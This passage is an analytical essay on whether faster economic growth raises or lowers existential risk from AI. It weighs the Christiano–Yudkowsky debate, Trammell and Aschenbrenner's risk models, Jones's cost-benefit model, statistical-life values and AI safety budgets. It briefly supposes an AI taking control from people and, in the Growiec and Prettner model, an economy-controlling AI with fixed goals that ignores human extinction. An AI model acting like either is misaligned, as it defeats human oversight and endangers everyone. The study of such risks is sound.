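Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the argument depended on a long list of claims, and that he would not give any of them a probability above one half:

1. Whether people build safe or unsafe AI matters more to the future than anything else.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The result depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable.
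4. Compared with building unsafe AI, the main difficulty in finding this theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% rise in economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI researchers work in parallel.

He put the probability that all five claims are true at less than 1%. Five independent claims that are each 50% likely would all be true about 3% of the time, so he must have thought some of them were considerably less than 50% likely.

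Christiano also thought the harm would be small even if every claim were true. He guessed that a lasting 1% rise in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and that each year of such a rise might make it 0.002% worse. Multiplying 0.002% by a probability of 1% gives 0.00002%. He argued that almost any other effect of growth would outweigh this harm, and that a lower risk of war alone would probably outweigh it many times over.

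Yudkowsky gave much higher odds. He thought the second claim was irrelevant, since even 80 years might not be enough time, and he combined the third and fourth because they seemed to describe the same problem.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe AI decides the future | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83% to 91% |
| Safety depends on insights that take time, more than unsafe AI does | 2:1 to 4:1 | 67% to 80% |
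| Growth affects AI work | 10:1 or better | At least 91% |

If the claims are independent and the last probability is 91%, the probability that all three are true is about 50% to 66%, at least 50 times Christiano's figure. But under Christiano's estimate of the harm, a 1% rise in productivity for a year still makes the future only about 0.001% worse.

The small size of the effect did not bother Yudkowsky because he was asking whether it was good or bad. If AI determines the whole future, he reasoned, growth matters in the long run only through its effect on AI. Even a small harmful effect would then make growth bad overall, unless growth also helped with AI in some larger way. He admitted that growth might have many such benefits, and saw this as the main weakness of his argument, but he wanted to see at least one described in detail.

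They also disagreed about what a long list of steps can show. Yudkowsky thought people could make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, a mistake he called the "unpacking fallacy". Before the first Moon landing, someone could have listed many things that had to go right and multiplied their probabilities to get a tiny number. Some of those steps would have turned out unnecessary, and engineers might have found ways around others. Later steps also become more likely once earlier ones have succeeded. He thought people should test the opposite conclusion by dividing it into steps too.

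Christiano did not think this was a fallacy. He had estimated the effect of one chain of events, and a long chain is unlikely. The argument can fail in many ways, so its opposite is not another single chain. He added that most events that happened had also been unlikely beforehand, just as a winning lottery number was unlikely to win.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in 1994. People thought a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" was more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. But any one of the causes they listed would be enough, whereas all the requirements on Christiano's list have to be true. The experiment also does not show which way of asking gives the better estimate.

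Yudkowsky's criticism applies best to the third and fourth steps, which overlap, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the total too low. The general conclusion also doesn't require some of the steps. In Dai's example, slower growth could help even if safety research has no more serial depth than other AI research, as long as the number of people who care about safety keeps rising.

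Christiano makes a stronger point when he says that other accounts of AI safety lead to different conclusions. Safety might depend on a particular problem that more researchers could solve sooner, or on which of two methods developers try first. He compared safe AI to a dam whose builders need a good theory before they start. It would be strange to claim that adding people to the project makes the builders less likely to understand the dam, on the grounds that one of them might find a crude way to build it first.

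This comparison seems apt for a single well-run project but less apt for a competitive industry. Dam builders can wait until their engineers are satisfied, but an AI company that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not. A crude method that works can therefore spread before anyone understands it.

Christiano also asked whether anyone would judge the economic progress of 1600 by its effect on AI research. He argued that growth's direct effect on AI matters more the closer the growth is to the time when people build AI. This part of his objection is weaker now than in 2013, since much new investment goes directly into AI. But growth also has less time to compound before a takeoff.

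### What remains of the argument today

The premise that unsafe AI benefits more from raw computing power than safe AI does has held up fairly well, since developers came to rely on general methods that use a lot of it. Yudkowsky was more confident about the danger of faster chips than about that of faster economic growth. He thought a world where chips improved by only 4% or 5% a year would be much more likely to survive. Its developers would have to find better algorithms for weaker hardware, and people might find ways to increase human intelligence before they built powerful AI.

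Safety research has changed in ways he did not expect. Researchers now run experiments on large language models, which they could not do before those models existed. If the last two of the six discoveries in the earlier example require experiments on nearly human-level AI, ten extra years before such AI exists cannot help with them directly, though those years might help with the first four. This is partly why some people prefer extra time during a takeoff to extra time before it.

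Experiments also need chips. A safety researcher who can't afford computing power may have to wait for a company to give them access to its models. Faster growth could therefore help this kind of safety research more than it would have helped the mathematical work of 2013. But companies have strong commercial reasons to use the same chips to make AI more capable.

AI assistants could shorten each step in a chain of safety research. If each discovery took one year instead of four, a chain of six would take six years instead of 24. AI can speed up other AI research as well, so it changes which research finishes first only if it helps one kind more. It probably helps most where a computer can check the results. Developers can measure whether a new method makes a model better at programming, but it is much harder to test whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has created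 yet.

A large group of AIs doing research may also find fewer new insights than its size would lead us to expect. Trammell notes that copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. A hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did by disagreeing with each other. But AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. Trammell expects developers to make them more diverse eventually, but safety researchers may need that diversity early in a takeoff.

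### Slowing AI without slowing the economy

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, rather than changing the speed of all technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a similar idea, differential intellectual progress. For AI, this means that safety work should advance faster than capability work.

An example shows how this differs from slowing the whole economy. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and researchers need 12 years to learn how to control it.

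| What changes | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety methods are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 12 years |
| All research slows by 20% | 12.5 years | 15 years |
| Only work on AI capability slows by 20% | 12.5 years | 12 years |
| Only safety research speeds up by 25% | 10 years | 9.6 years |

In this example, a general slowdown leaves safety two and a half years behind instead of two. Slower growth would help only if safety research kept most of its pace. That could happen if the steps in the research took a fixed time, but a recession might cut the donations and company budgets that pay for it. In the third and fourth rows, the order changes without a weaker economy.

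Many inventions help both safety research and other AI research. For example, a method that helps researchers understand an AI model may also help them improve it. Suppose it speeds up safety research by 20% and other AI research by 10%. Safety methods are then ready in ten years instead of twelve, and dangerous AI arrives in about nine years instead of ten. The gap shrinks from two years to less than one, but dangerous AI also arrives about 11 months sooner. If the remaining safety work consists of steps that nobody can speed up, the invention could do more harm than good.

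The same reasoning applies to people who earn money and give some of it away. A new company adds very little to the world economy, but a donation from its founder can be a large part of a small field's budget. Yudkowsky agreed that a start-up whose founders gave a noticeable share of the wealth to such causes would probably help safety more than its added growth would hurt it.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The postponement is probably so short because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other companies have not stopped.

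Slowing the economy would be an expensive way to gain even two or three days. Making the world economy 1% smaller would set compute back by only about four days, but it would cost more than $1 trillion a year, and most of the loss would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI.

The contrast is greater for longer delays. Larsen and Dean expect their limit on capabilities research to cause a one-year delay. At the current pace of compute growth, the world economy would have to be about 60% smaller to put compute a year behind.

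A slowdown in AI research could make things worse, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns, if the people seeking fast breakthroughs kept going while everyone else stopped to think. It considers the danger of one country falling behind another fairly small compared with the benefit of slower technological progress worldwide, partly because most civilian technology spreads across borders. This view was easier to accept in 2013, before the United States and China began to treat AI as a contest for military and economic power.

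## The argument that faster growth lowers total risk

Besides disputing Yudkowsky's premises, Paul Christiano argued in the discussion of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* that growth makes a good future more likely. He started from the idea that speeding up everything equally would change only the dates, because the same events would still happen in the same order. On this view, growth can help or harm only by speeding up some things more than others.

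### What growth does not speed up

Christiano thought growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science, education and better government. It does not speed up ageing, disease or natural disasters, and it only partly speeds up accidents, conflicts and resource depletion. If people are mostly trying to do good things, people in a faster-growing world will get more of them done for each war or disaster.

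If a major war has a 1% chance of starting each year, however fast the economy grows, and powerful AI is 50 years away, the chance that a war comes first is 39%. If growth shortens the wait to 40 years, the chance falls to 33%. Christiano expected people under pressure from a war to take more risks with AI, for example by running a less safe system. Growth could also improve education. If everyone becomes 1% more productive but ages no faster, each person can learn 1% more in a lifetime, and Christiano expected better-educated people to be more likely to delay an AI when they should.

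Yudkowsky doubted that any of this would make much difference to AI. He thought people would have to decide sooner whether to run an AI, with less time for deep theories to develop. Both arguments rely on something that doesn't speed up with the economy, which is mainly the harm from war and ageing in Christiano's case and the benefit of careful thought in Yudkowsky's.

Growth most clearly reduces the risk from natural disasters, but that risk is small. Open Philanthropy's *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* lists asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics among the risks that development clearly reduces. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. Eliminating that risk ten years sooner would therefore reduce the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 87,000.

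Most of the danger comes from people, and progress can make that danger arrive sooner too. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if humanity reached every stage of its development a year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage. But if an invention of its own ends humanity, that end also comes a year early.

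Christiano did not think the overall benefit of growth was large. In *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013), for example, he argued that progress brings new problems almost as fast as it improves people's ability to solve them. He thought the balance between helpful and harmful kinds of progress mattered far more than the overall pace.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, an economist and an investor, reach a more favourable conclusion about growth. They begin with state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, a world with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent their use faces some danger every year, even if nobody invents anything new. The basic model has four steps:

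1. The hazard rate, or the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Call it $\delta(A)$. Technology here includes protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones.
2. The probability that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is $\exp\left(-\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt\right)$. The integral adds up the hazard over all future years, and its value is the cumulative risk.
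3. Technology passes through each level once, so the same total can be added up level by level instead of year by year:

$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$

4. The speed of progress, $\dot{A}$, is in the denominator. Moving through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk from that range.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology at which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. If this takes 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.05, which gives a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 40 years, the chance is 3.9%. Moving through the stage 25% faster therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

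The result holds even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress brings that stage forward, so risk rises in the short run and people at the time may think growth was a mistake. But the world would have had to pass through that stage anyway, and it has spent less time in the present one.

Growth can lower the probability of catastrophe only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast the economy grows. *Book Review*, an online review of an earlier version of the work, repeats an argument from Trammell based on this. If growth will continue anyway and always affects risk in the same direction, but nobody knows which, people might as well speed it up. They will either reach safety sooner or lose nothing in the long run, because a catastrophe would have happened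 anyway. Anyone who cares about the people alive before the catastrophe would still want it to come later.

Stopping technological progress is dangerous in this model because the hazard rate then stays constant. At 0.1% a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. Suppose instead that the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and halves whenever the technology level doubles. If technology grows by 2% a year, the cumulative risk over an infinite future is only about 5%. But if technology rises by the same fixed amount each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly and a catastrophe is eventually certain, just as it is when progress stops.

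### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The basic model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

$C = Ax, \qquad \delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$

Here $C$ is consumption, $A$ is now the most that society could consume with its technology, and $x$ is the share it chooses to consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on safety measures or by not using some profitable technologies. The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall level of danger. A higher $\alpha$ means new technology adds more danger, and a higher $\beta$ means giving up consumption removes more of it. The table shows three choices society could make when its technology level doubles, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$.

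| Choice | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consume the same share | Doubles | Doubles |
| Keep the danger constant | Rises 41% | Stays the same |
| Keep consumption constant | Stays the same | Halves |

Two things push a richer society towards the safer choices. Each extra bit of consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, so giving it up costs them less. They also have a better future to lose. The planner should keep giving up consumption until

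$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v$

The left side is the benefit of a small percentage rise in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra danger, where $v$ is the value of the future. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone.

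When $\gamma$ is above 1, the value of the future also approaches a limit, so the hazard rate has to fall as consumption rises. For example, if $\gamma$ is 1.5 and $v$ is already near its limit, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard rate that the planner will accept. In a poor society, consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it to reduce risk, and risk rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer.

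In their simulation, $\gamma$ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then falls. The probability that the world survives from now on is about 65%. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten fairly dangerous years.

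The leap helps so little because most of the danger lies further ahead. Permanently doubling the growth rate of technology would help much more. The world would spend half as long at each level of technology, and the probability of survival would rise to at least 80%. The prospect of a richer future would also immediately make the planner more careful.

These results depend on several assumptions. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough and a catastrophe is certain. If $\gamma$ is below 1, faster growth can make it happen sooner. Growth also has to stay fast. With the values in the simulation, a catastrophe is certain if technology rises only with the fifth power of time, a path on which the growth rate drops to 0.5% a year after 1,000 years. The results also assume that someone chooses the right amount of safety for the whole world. Real governments may not do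 this, however rich their countries become.

### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth makes a catastrophe certain. Danger rises with technology, while safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of growth. The hazard rate is $A_t x_t$, where $t$ is the number of years from now. Technology follows $A_t = (1+t)^k$, so a higher $k$ means faster progress. The planner no longer controls $x_t$, which is fixed at $(1+t)^{-2}$.

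Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. If $k$ is 0.5, it falls quickly enough that the world has a 98% chance of surviving for ever. If $k$ is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain eventually. In that case, the world has an 83% chance of surviving the first century and about a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Yudkowsky had this kind of world in mind. More money may hardly speed up safety improvements that depend on a theory of safe AI whose steps must be worked out in order, or on a political movement that needs decades to win support. The basic model assumes that growth brings every protective measure forward as much as every danger, so it leaves out both this possibility and differential technological development, such as speeding up vaccines alone.

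### Risk from taking the next step

Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology and ends once the transition is over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare it to Russian roulette, using a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones. Each new technology is like pulling the trigger once, and pulling it sooner doesn't change the danger. If the world tries 100 new technologies and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.5%, whether this takes ten years or fifty. Faster growth doesn't change that total unless people decide to stop before trying all 100.

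Trying several dangerous technologies at once could also be worse than trying them one at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with a hazard rate proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$, the speed of progress raised to the power $\zeta$. Suppose that at the current speed, the world will spend 50 years developing a set of technologies, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The total risk is then 4.9%. The table shows what happens if the world moves twice as fast and finishes in 25 years.

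| Effect of doubling the speed | Hazard rate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change ($\zeta = 0$, pure state risk) | 0.1% a year | 2.5% |
| Rises by 41% ($\zeta = 0.5$) | 0.14% a year | 3.5% |
| Doubles ($\zeta = 1$, Russian roulette) | 0.2% a year | 4.9% |
| Quadruples ($\zeta = 2$) | 0.4% a year | 9.5% |

If the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with speed, slower growth is safer, because the extra danger each year outweighs the shorter exposure.

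Faster progress creates more danger at any one time, which gives a good planner a reason to spend more on safety. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is less than $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$. With the values in the simulation, that limit is 5, compared with 1 without such a planner.

This depends on the generous assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases fits this assumption because it covers every laboratory in a city, but safety equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the problem and offer the model only as an illustration.

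In a new version of their paper, published in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, explains why such a rate can exist. Faster growth lowers state risk but can raise transition risk, so at some speed the two effects balance. If there is any state risk, that speed is above zero.

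For example, suppose that doubling the speed of progress halves the cumulative state risk and doubles the transition risk, as it does if $\zeta$ is 2. If the cumulative state risk at today's speed is 5% and the transition risk is 1.25%, the safest speed is twice today's. If the transition risk is instead 20%, the safest speed is half of today's. In both cases, the two risks are equal at the safest speed.

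2PM concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, and that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". This conclusion is too strong, because a positive growth rate can still be much lower than the present one, and the result gives no reason to think the world is now growing too slowly.

### Which kind of risk AI poses

AI could create both kinds of risk. Building the first system that could take control from people looks like a transition risk, because people will either be safe afterwards or not. AI that helps terrorists make viruses would be a state risk, because the danger would continue every year until people found a defence. AI might also end other state risks, for example by preventing nuclear war or developing vaccines very quickly.

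The transition to powerful AI could easily become more dangerous as it speeds up. Developers learn about a model's faults by testing and using it, and if they build the next model sooner, they have less time to correct those faults. On the other hand, a good method for detecting deception might work on every company's models, but each company has to pay people and use computing power to supervise its own systems. Nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI.

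Some critics thought even the state-risk model was a poor guide to AI. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, a commenter asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI expect the outcome within 20 to 100 years. In one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first century.

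A temporary rise is consistent with the theory, since faster growth brings the most dangerous period forward. But the commenter was right to worry about the timescale. In the 2024 simulation, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If AI determines humanity's future within a few decades, this gradual increase in caution comes too late to help much.

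Carl Shulman made a different objection in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or losing an advantage, and may do so however rich they are. This seems especially relevant to AI, since the United States and China both see it as a source of military power. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. A race to build AI could be such a failure.

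The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version linked risk to consumption, while the worst risks probably come from technology. He still considered it the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper on existential risk. In the newer model, technology itself raises the hazard rate, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers him. It does answer his objection about consumption, but risk still falls only if spending can buy safety. If no amount of money could make a certain kind of AI safe, the only protection would be not to build it.

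A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if risk is low now and AI will soon make it very high. In the basic model, the height of the peak in risk does not matter, because the world has to pass through it at any growth rate. But the argument does depend on which period growth shortens. Growth before a takeoff mainly shortens the fairly safe period before powerful AI exists. It may do little to shorten the dangerous period, since AI systems will by then be driving much of the progress.

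By a rough calculation, the benefit could be small. At the current pace of compute growth, twenty years of economic growth at 4% instead of 1% would put the world about eight months ahead in computing power. If powerful AI arrives eight months sooner and eliminates all other risks, totaling 0.1% a year, the world avoids a risk of about 0.07%. Eight more months of preparation would avoid more risk than that if they reduced AI risk from 10% to 9.9%. The benefit of earlier AI would be ten times as large if the other risks totaled 1% a year, but zero if AI did nothing to reduce them.

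AI could also create a state risk that gets worse with growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine an AI that controls the economy and doesn't notice that growth is slowly making human extinction more likely, perhaps through pollution. Because its goals are fixed, it spends nothing on protection. If the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, humanity's expected survival time is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so growth of 20% a year instead of 5% would halve the expected survival time.

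*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, finds that equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn the model's conclusions. It finds only some more limited conclusions robust, including that better-off people care more about preserving their future relative to consuming more today. This judgement seems fair for the newer versions of the model too. They show that slower growth is not automatically safer, but whether it is safer for AI depends on their assumptions.

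### How much risk the growth would be worth

Some people might accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for the growth that AI could bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk would be reasonable. In his first model, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

$\delta\, v(c) \leq g$

Here $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth it. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so people should stop immediately.

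As people get richer, they value life more and become less willing to accept the risk. With the 1% risk, they should stop when $v$ reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total risk of about one in three. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%.

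Jones's second model treats AI as a pure transition risk. People choose once whether to use AI, and it either kills everyone immediately or gives them much faster growth forever. Without AI, the economy grows at 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
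|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because people who are already fairly rich have little to gain from it. Longer lives can justify more risk, because each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction much worse and so accept less risk than the table suggests.

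Growth before a takeoff gives people more to lose. Twenty years of growth at 3% instead of 1% would leave Americans 48% richer, which would lower the 4.9% in the table to about 3.3%. A richer society therefore has a better reason to wait for safer AI, although its companies and government might not act on it.

Jones's calculation leaves out nuclear war and other existing threats to humanity, which AI might remove. If these threats posed a combined risk of 0.1% a year and AI ended them, the AI risk worth taking would roughly double, from 4.9% to about 9.6%.

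Growiec and Prettner find that people should accept far less risk. They compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to 30% growth after one. With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and future wellbeing discounted by 3% a year, a planner who cares equally about everyone would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If AI were certain to cause extinction later, the planner would accept it only if people had at least 196 years first. With $\gamma$ at 2, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 0.001%, but with $\gamma$ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

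The very low limits come largely from an assumption about how well off people already are. Working backwards from the results gives today's consumption as about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. This would make sense only if people could live on about a dollar a year. In Jones's model with $\gamma$ at 2, today's consumption is only seven times that level, so people still have something to gain from growth. With Jones's value for a year of life, the 0.28% limit rises to about 16% and the 0.001% limit to about 8%.

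Growiec and Prettner's general conclusion that the world should spend much more on AI safety does not depend on the very low limits. They report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 10% to 25%. These estimates are well above the risk that Jones's model allows when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, unless AI also helps people live much longer.

Delaying AI is also usually an option. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. With his figures for 10% growth and $\gamma$ at 2, a year's delay is about as bad for people as a 0.2-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Including existing dangers of 0.1% a year raises that to about 0.3 points. On those assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.7%.

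## Whether wealth makes people more careful with AI

Richer people usually spend more to protect themselves. The argument that growth lowers total risk assumes that richer societies will also spend more on protection from dangerous technology. But a richer society can also spend more on making AI more capable. Growth makes people more careful only if it leads them to value safety more relative to the other things money can buy.

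### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Economists measure the demand for safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people each pay $71 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $7.1 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the VSL is $7.1 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives this figure for its 38 member countries, most of which are rich. Researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs.

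The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The table shows what three elasticities mean for someone who now pays $71, if twenty years of growth at 3% instead of 1% made them 48% richer.

| Elasticity | Payment for the same reduction in risk | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $86 | Falls by 18% |
| 1 | $105 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | $128 | Rises by 22% |

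The richer person pays more in every row but accepts less risk from AI only in the last row. Suppose AI would raise everyone's income by 10% but also carry a small risk of death. If the elasticity is 1, rich and poor people would give up the same share of their income to avoid that risk, so they would accept the same level of risk for the 10% gain. If the elasticity is below 1, richer people would accept a higher risk for the same percentage gain.

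Most estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are close to 1. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 VSL estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, and most versions of the analysis put the elasticity between 1.0 and 1.1. The simplest version has a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.55. These results come largely from comparing rich countries with poor ones. Following the same countries as they get richer would be better evidence about the effect of growth, but the version that does this puts the elasticity at 1.6 with a confidence interval of −1.5 to 4.8, which is too wide to be useful.

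The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) seems to be lower in rich countries, which matters because they build most of the advanced AI. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* puts it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, which uses surveys of what people say they would pay, finds about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The OECD's VSL for the European Union is $8.4 million, almost the same as the $8.5 million for the United States, although Americans have considerably higher incomes. Published estimates may also be too high, because journals prefer striking results. Researchers who pooled 101 estimates and corrected for this bias got a range of about 0.25 to 0.63.

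These numbers don't favour the models in which wealth lowers risk. In Jones's model, the elasticity equals $\gamma + 1/v$, where $v$, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, is about 6, so an elasticity of 1.1 implies that $\gamma$ is about 0.9. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if $\gamma$ is above 1, and the value of 1.5 in their simulation corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.7. The evidence doesn't refute these models, because the OECD's interval reaches high enough to allow values of $\gamma$ above 1.

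The VSL is also an imperfect guide to what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, while someone who pays for AI safety research shares the benefit with eight billion others and so has good reason to let them pay instead. But people may also care about humanity's survival for reasons unrelated to their own risk of dying. That concern might grow faster with income than the VSL does, though studies of car safety and dangerous jobs can't show whether it does.

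### What surveys find in richer and poorer countries

People in advanced economies are warier of AI than people in emerging ones. The largest comparison is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the start of 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The table shows some of the results reported in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025).

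| Answer | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some AI training or education | About a third | About half |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 38% | About half |

This doesn't necessarily mean that wealth makes people more careful. Within countries, people with higher incomes trust AI more than people with middle or low incomes. Some of the richest countries in the survey, including Norway, Switzerland and Singapore, also have fairly high trust. And the "emerging" group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer per person than Latvia, one of the "advanced" economies.

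Hope of getting richer may explain the difference better than wealth does. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies larger relative benefits, and that these people see it as a way to speed up economic progress. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, based on a survey in 30 countries, finds that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. If so, a country might become warier of AI as it gets richer, but more enthusiastic about it while the economy is growing fast.

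Sampling could exaggerate the gap. Online surveys in poorer countries often reach people who are more urban, better educated and better off than average, and such people tend to trust AI most. Gillespie and colleagues find that the gap remains after they adjust for age and education, but this does not remove every difference between the samples. People in different countries may also use words such as "trust" and "worry" differently, or differ in how readily they agree with any survey statement.

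More importantly, the questions are not about catastrophe. In the Melbourne survey, trusting AI means being willing, for example, to rely on its output or give it information. The harms that worry people include job loss, misinformation and loss of privacy. Someone could worry about all of these, or oppose a data centre near their home, without ever having thought about AI escaping human control.

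Still, ordinary worries can lead to rules that also reduce larger dangers. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of respondents think AI needs regulation, and only 43% think their country's laws are good enough. Respondents in emerging economies are more often satisfied with current safeguards.

### Safety budgets and capability budgets

If wealth made AI companies more careful, safety research would receive a growing, or at least steady, share of their spending. This is hard to check. Charities and governments publish many of their grants, but AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, and a lot of that work also has commercial value. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Estimates of the ratio of safety to capability spending therefore depend heavily on how one classifies such work, and there is no good evidence that the ratio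 has risen.

Capability budgets have grown so fast that it would be difficult to keep safety funding even at a steady ratio to them. To keep pace with Anthropic's compute bill, for example, funding for safety research would have had to rise roughly ninetyfold between 2023 and late 2026. Charities are unlikely to have increased their funding that much, so if the ratio has held steady, AI companies must have paid for most of the increase.

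OpenAI's best-known promise about safety spending shows how the share of a company's compute set aside for safety can fall as the company grows. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The promise did not cover compute bought later. If OpenAI's total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the promised amount would be about 4% of the total after two years and less than 1% after four. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI could afford much more compute in 2024 than in 2023, so a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain the reported shortfall.

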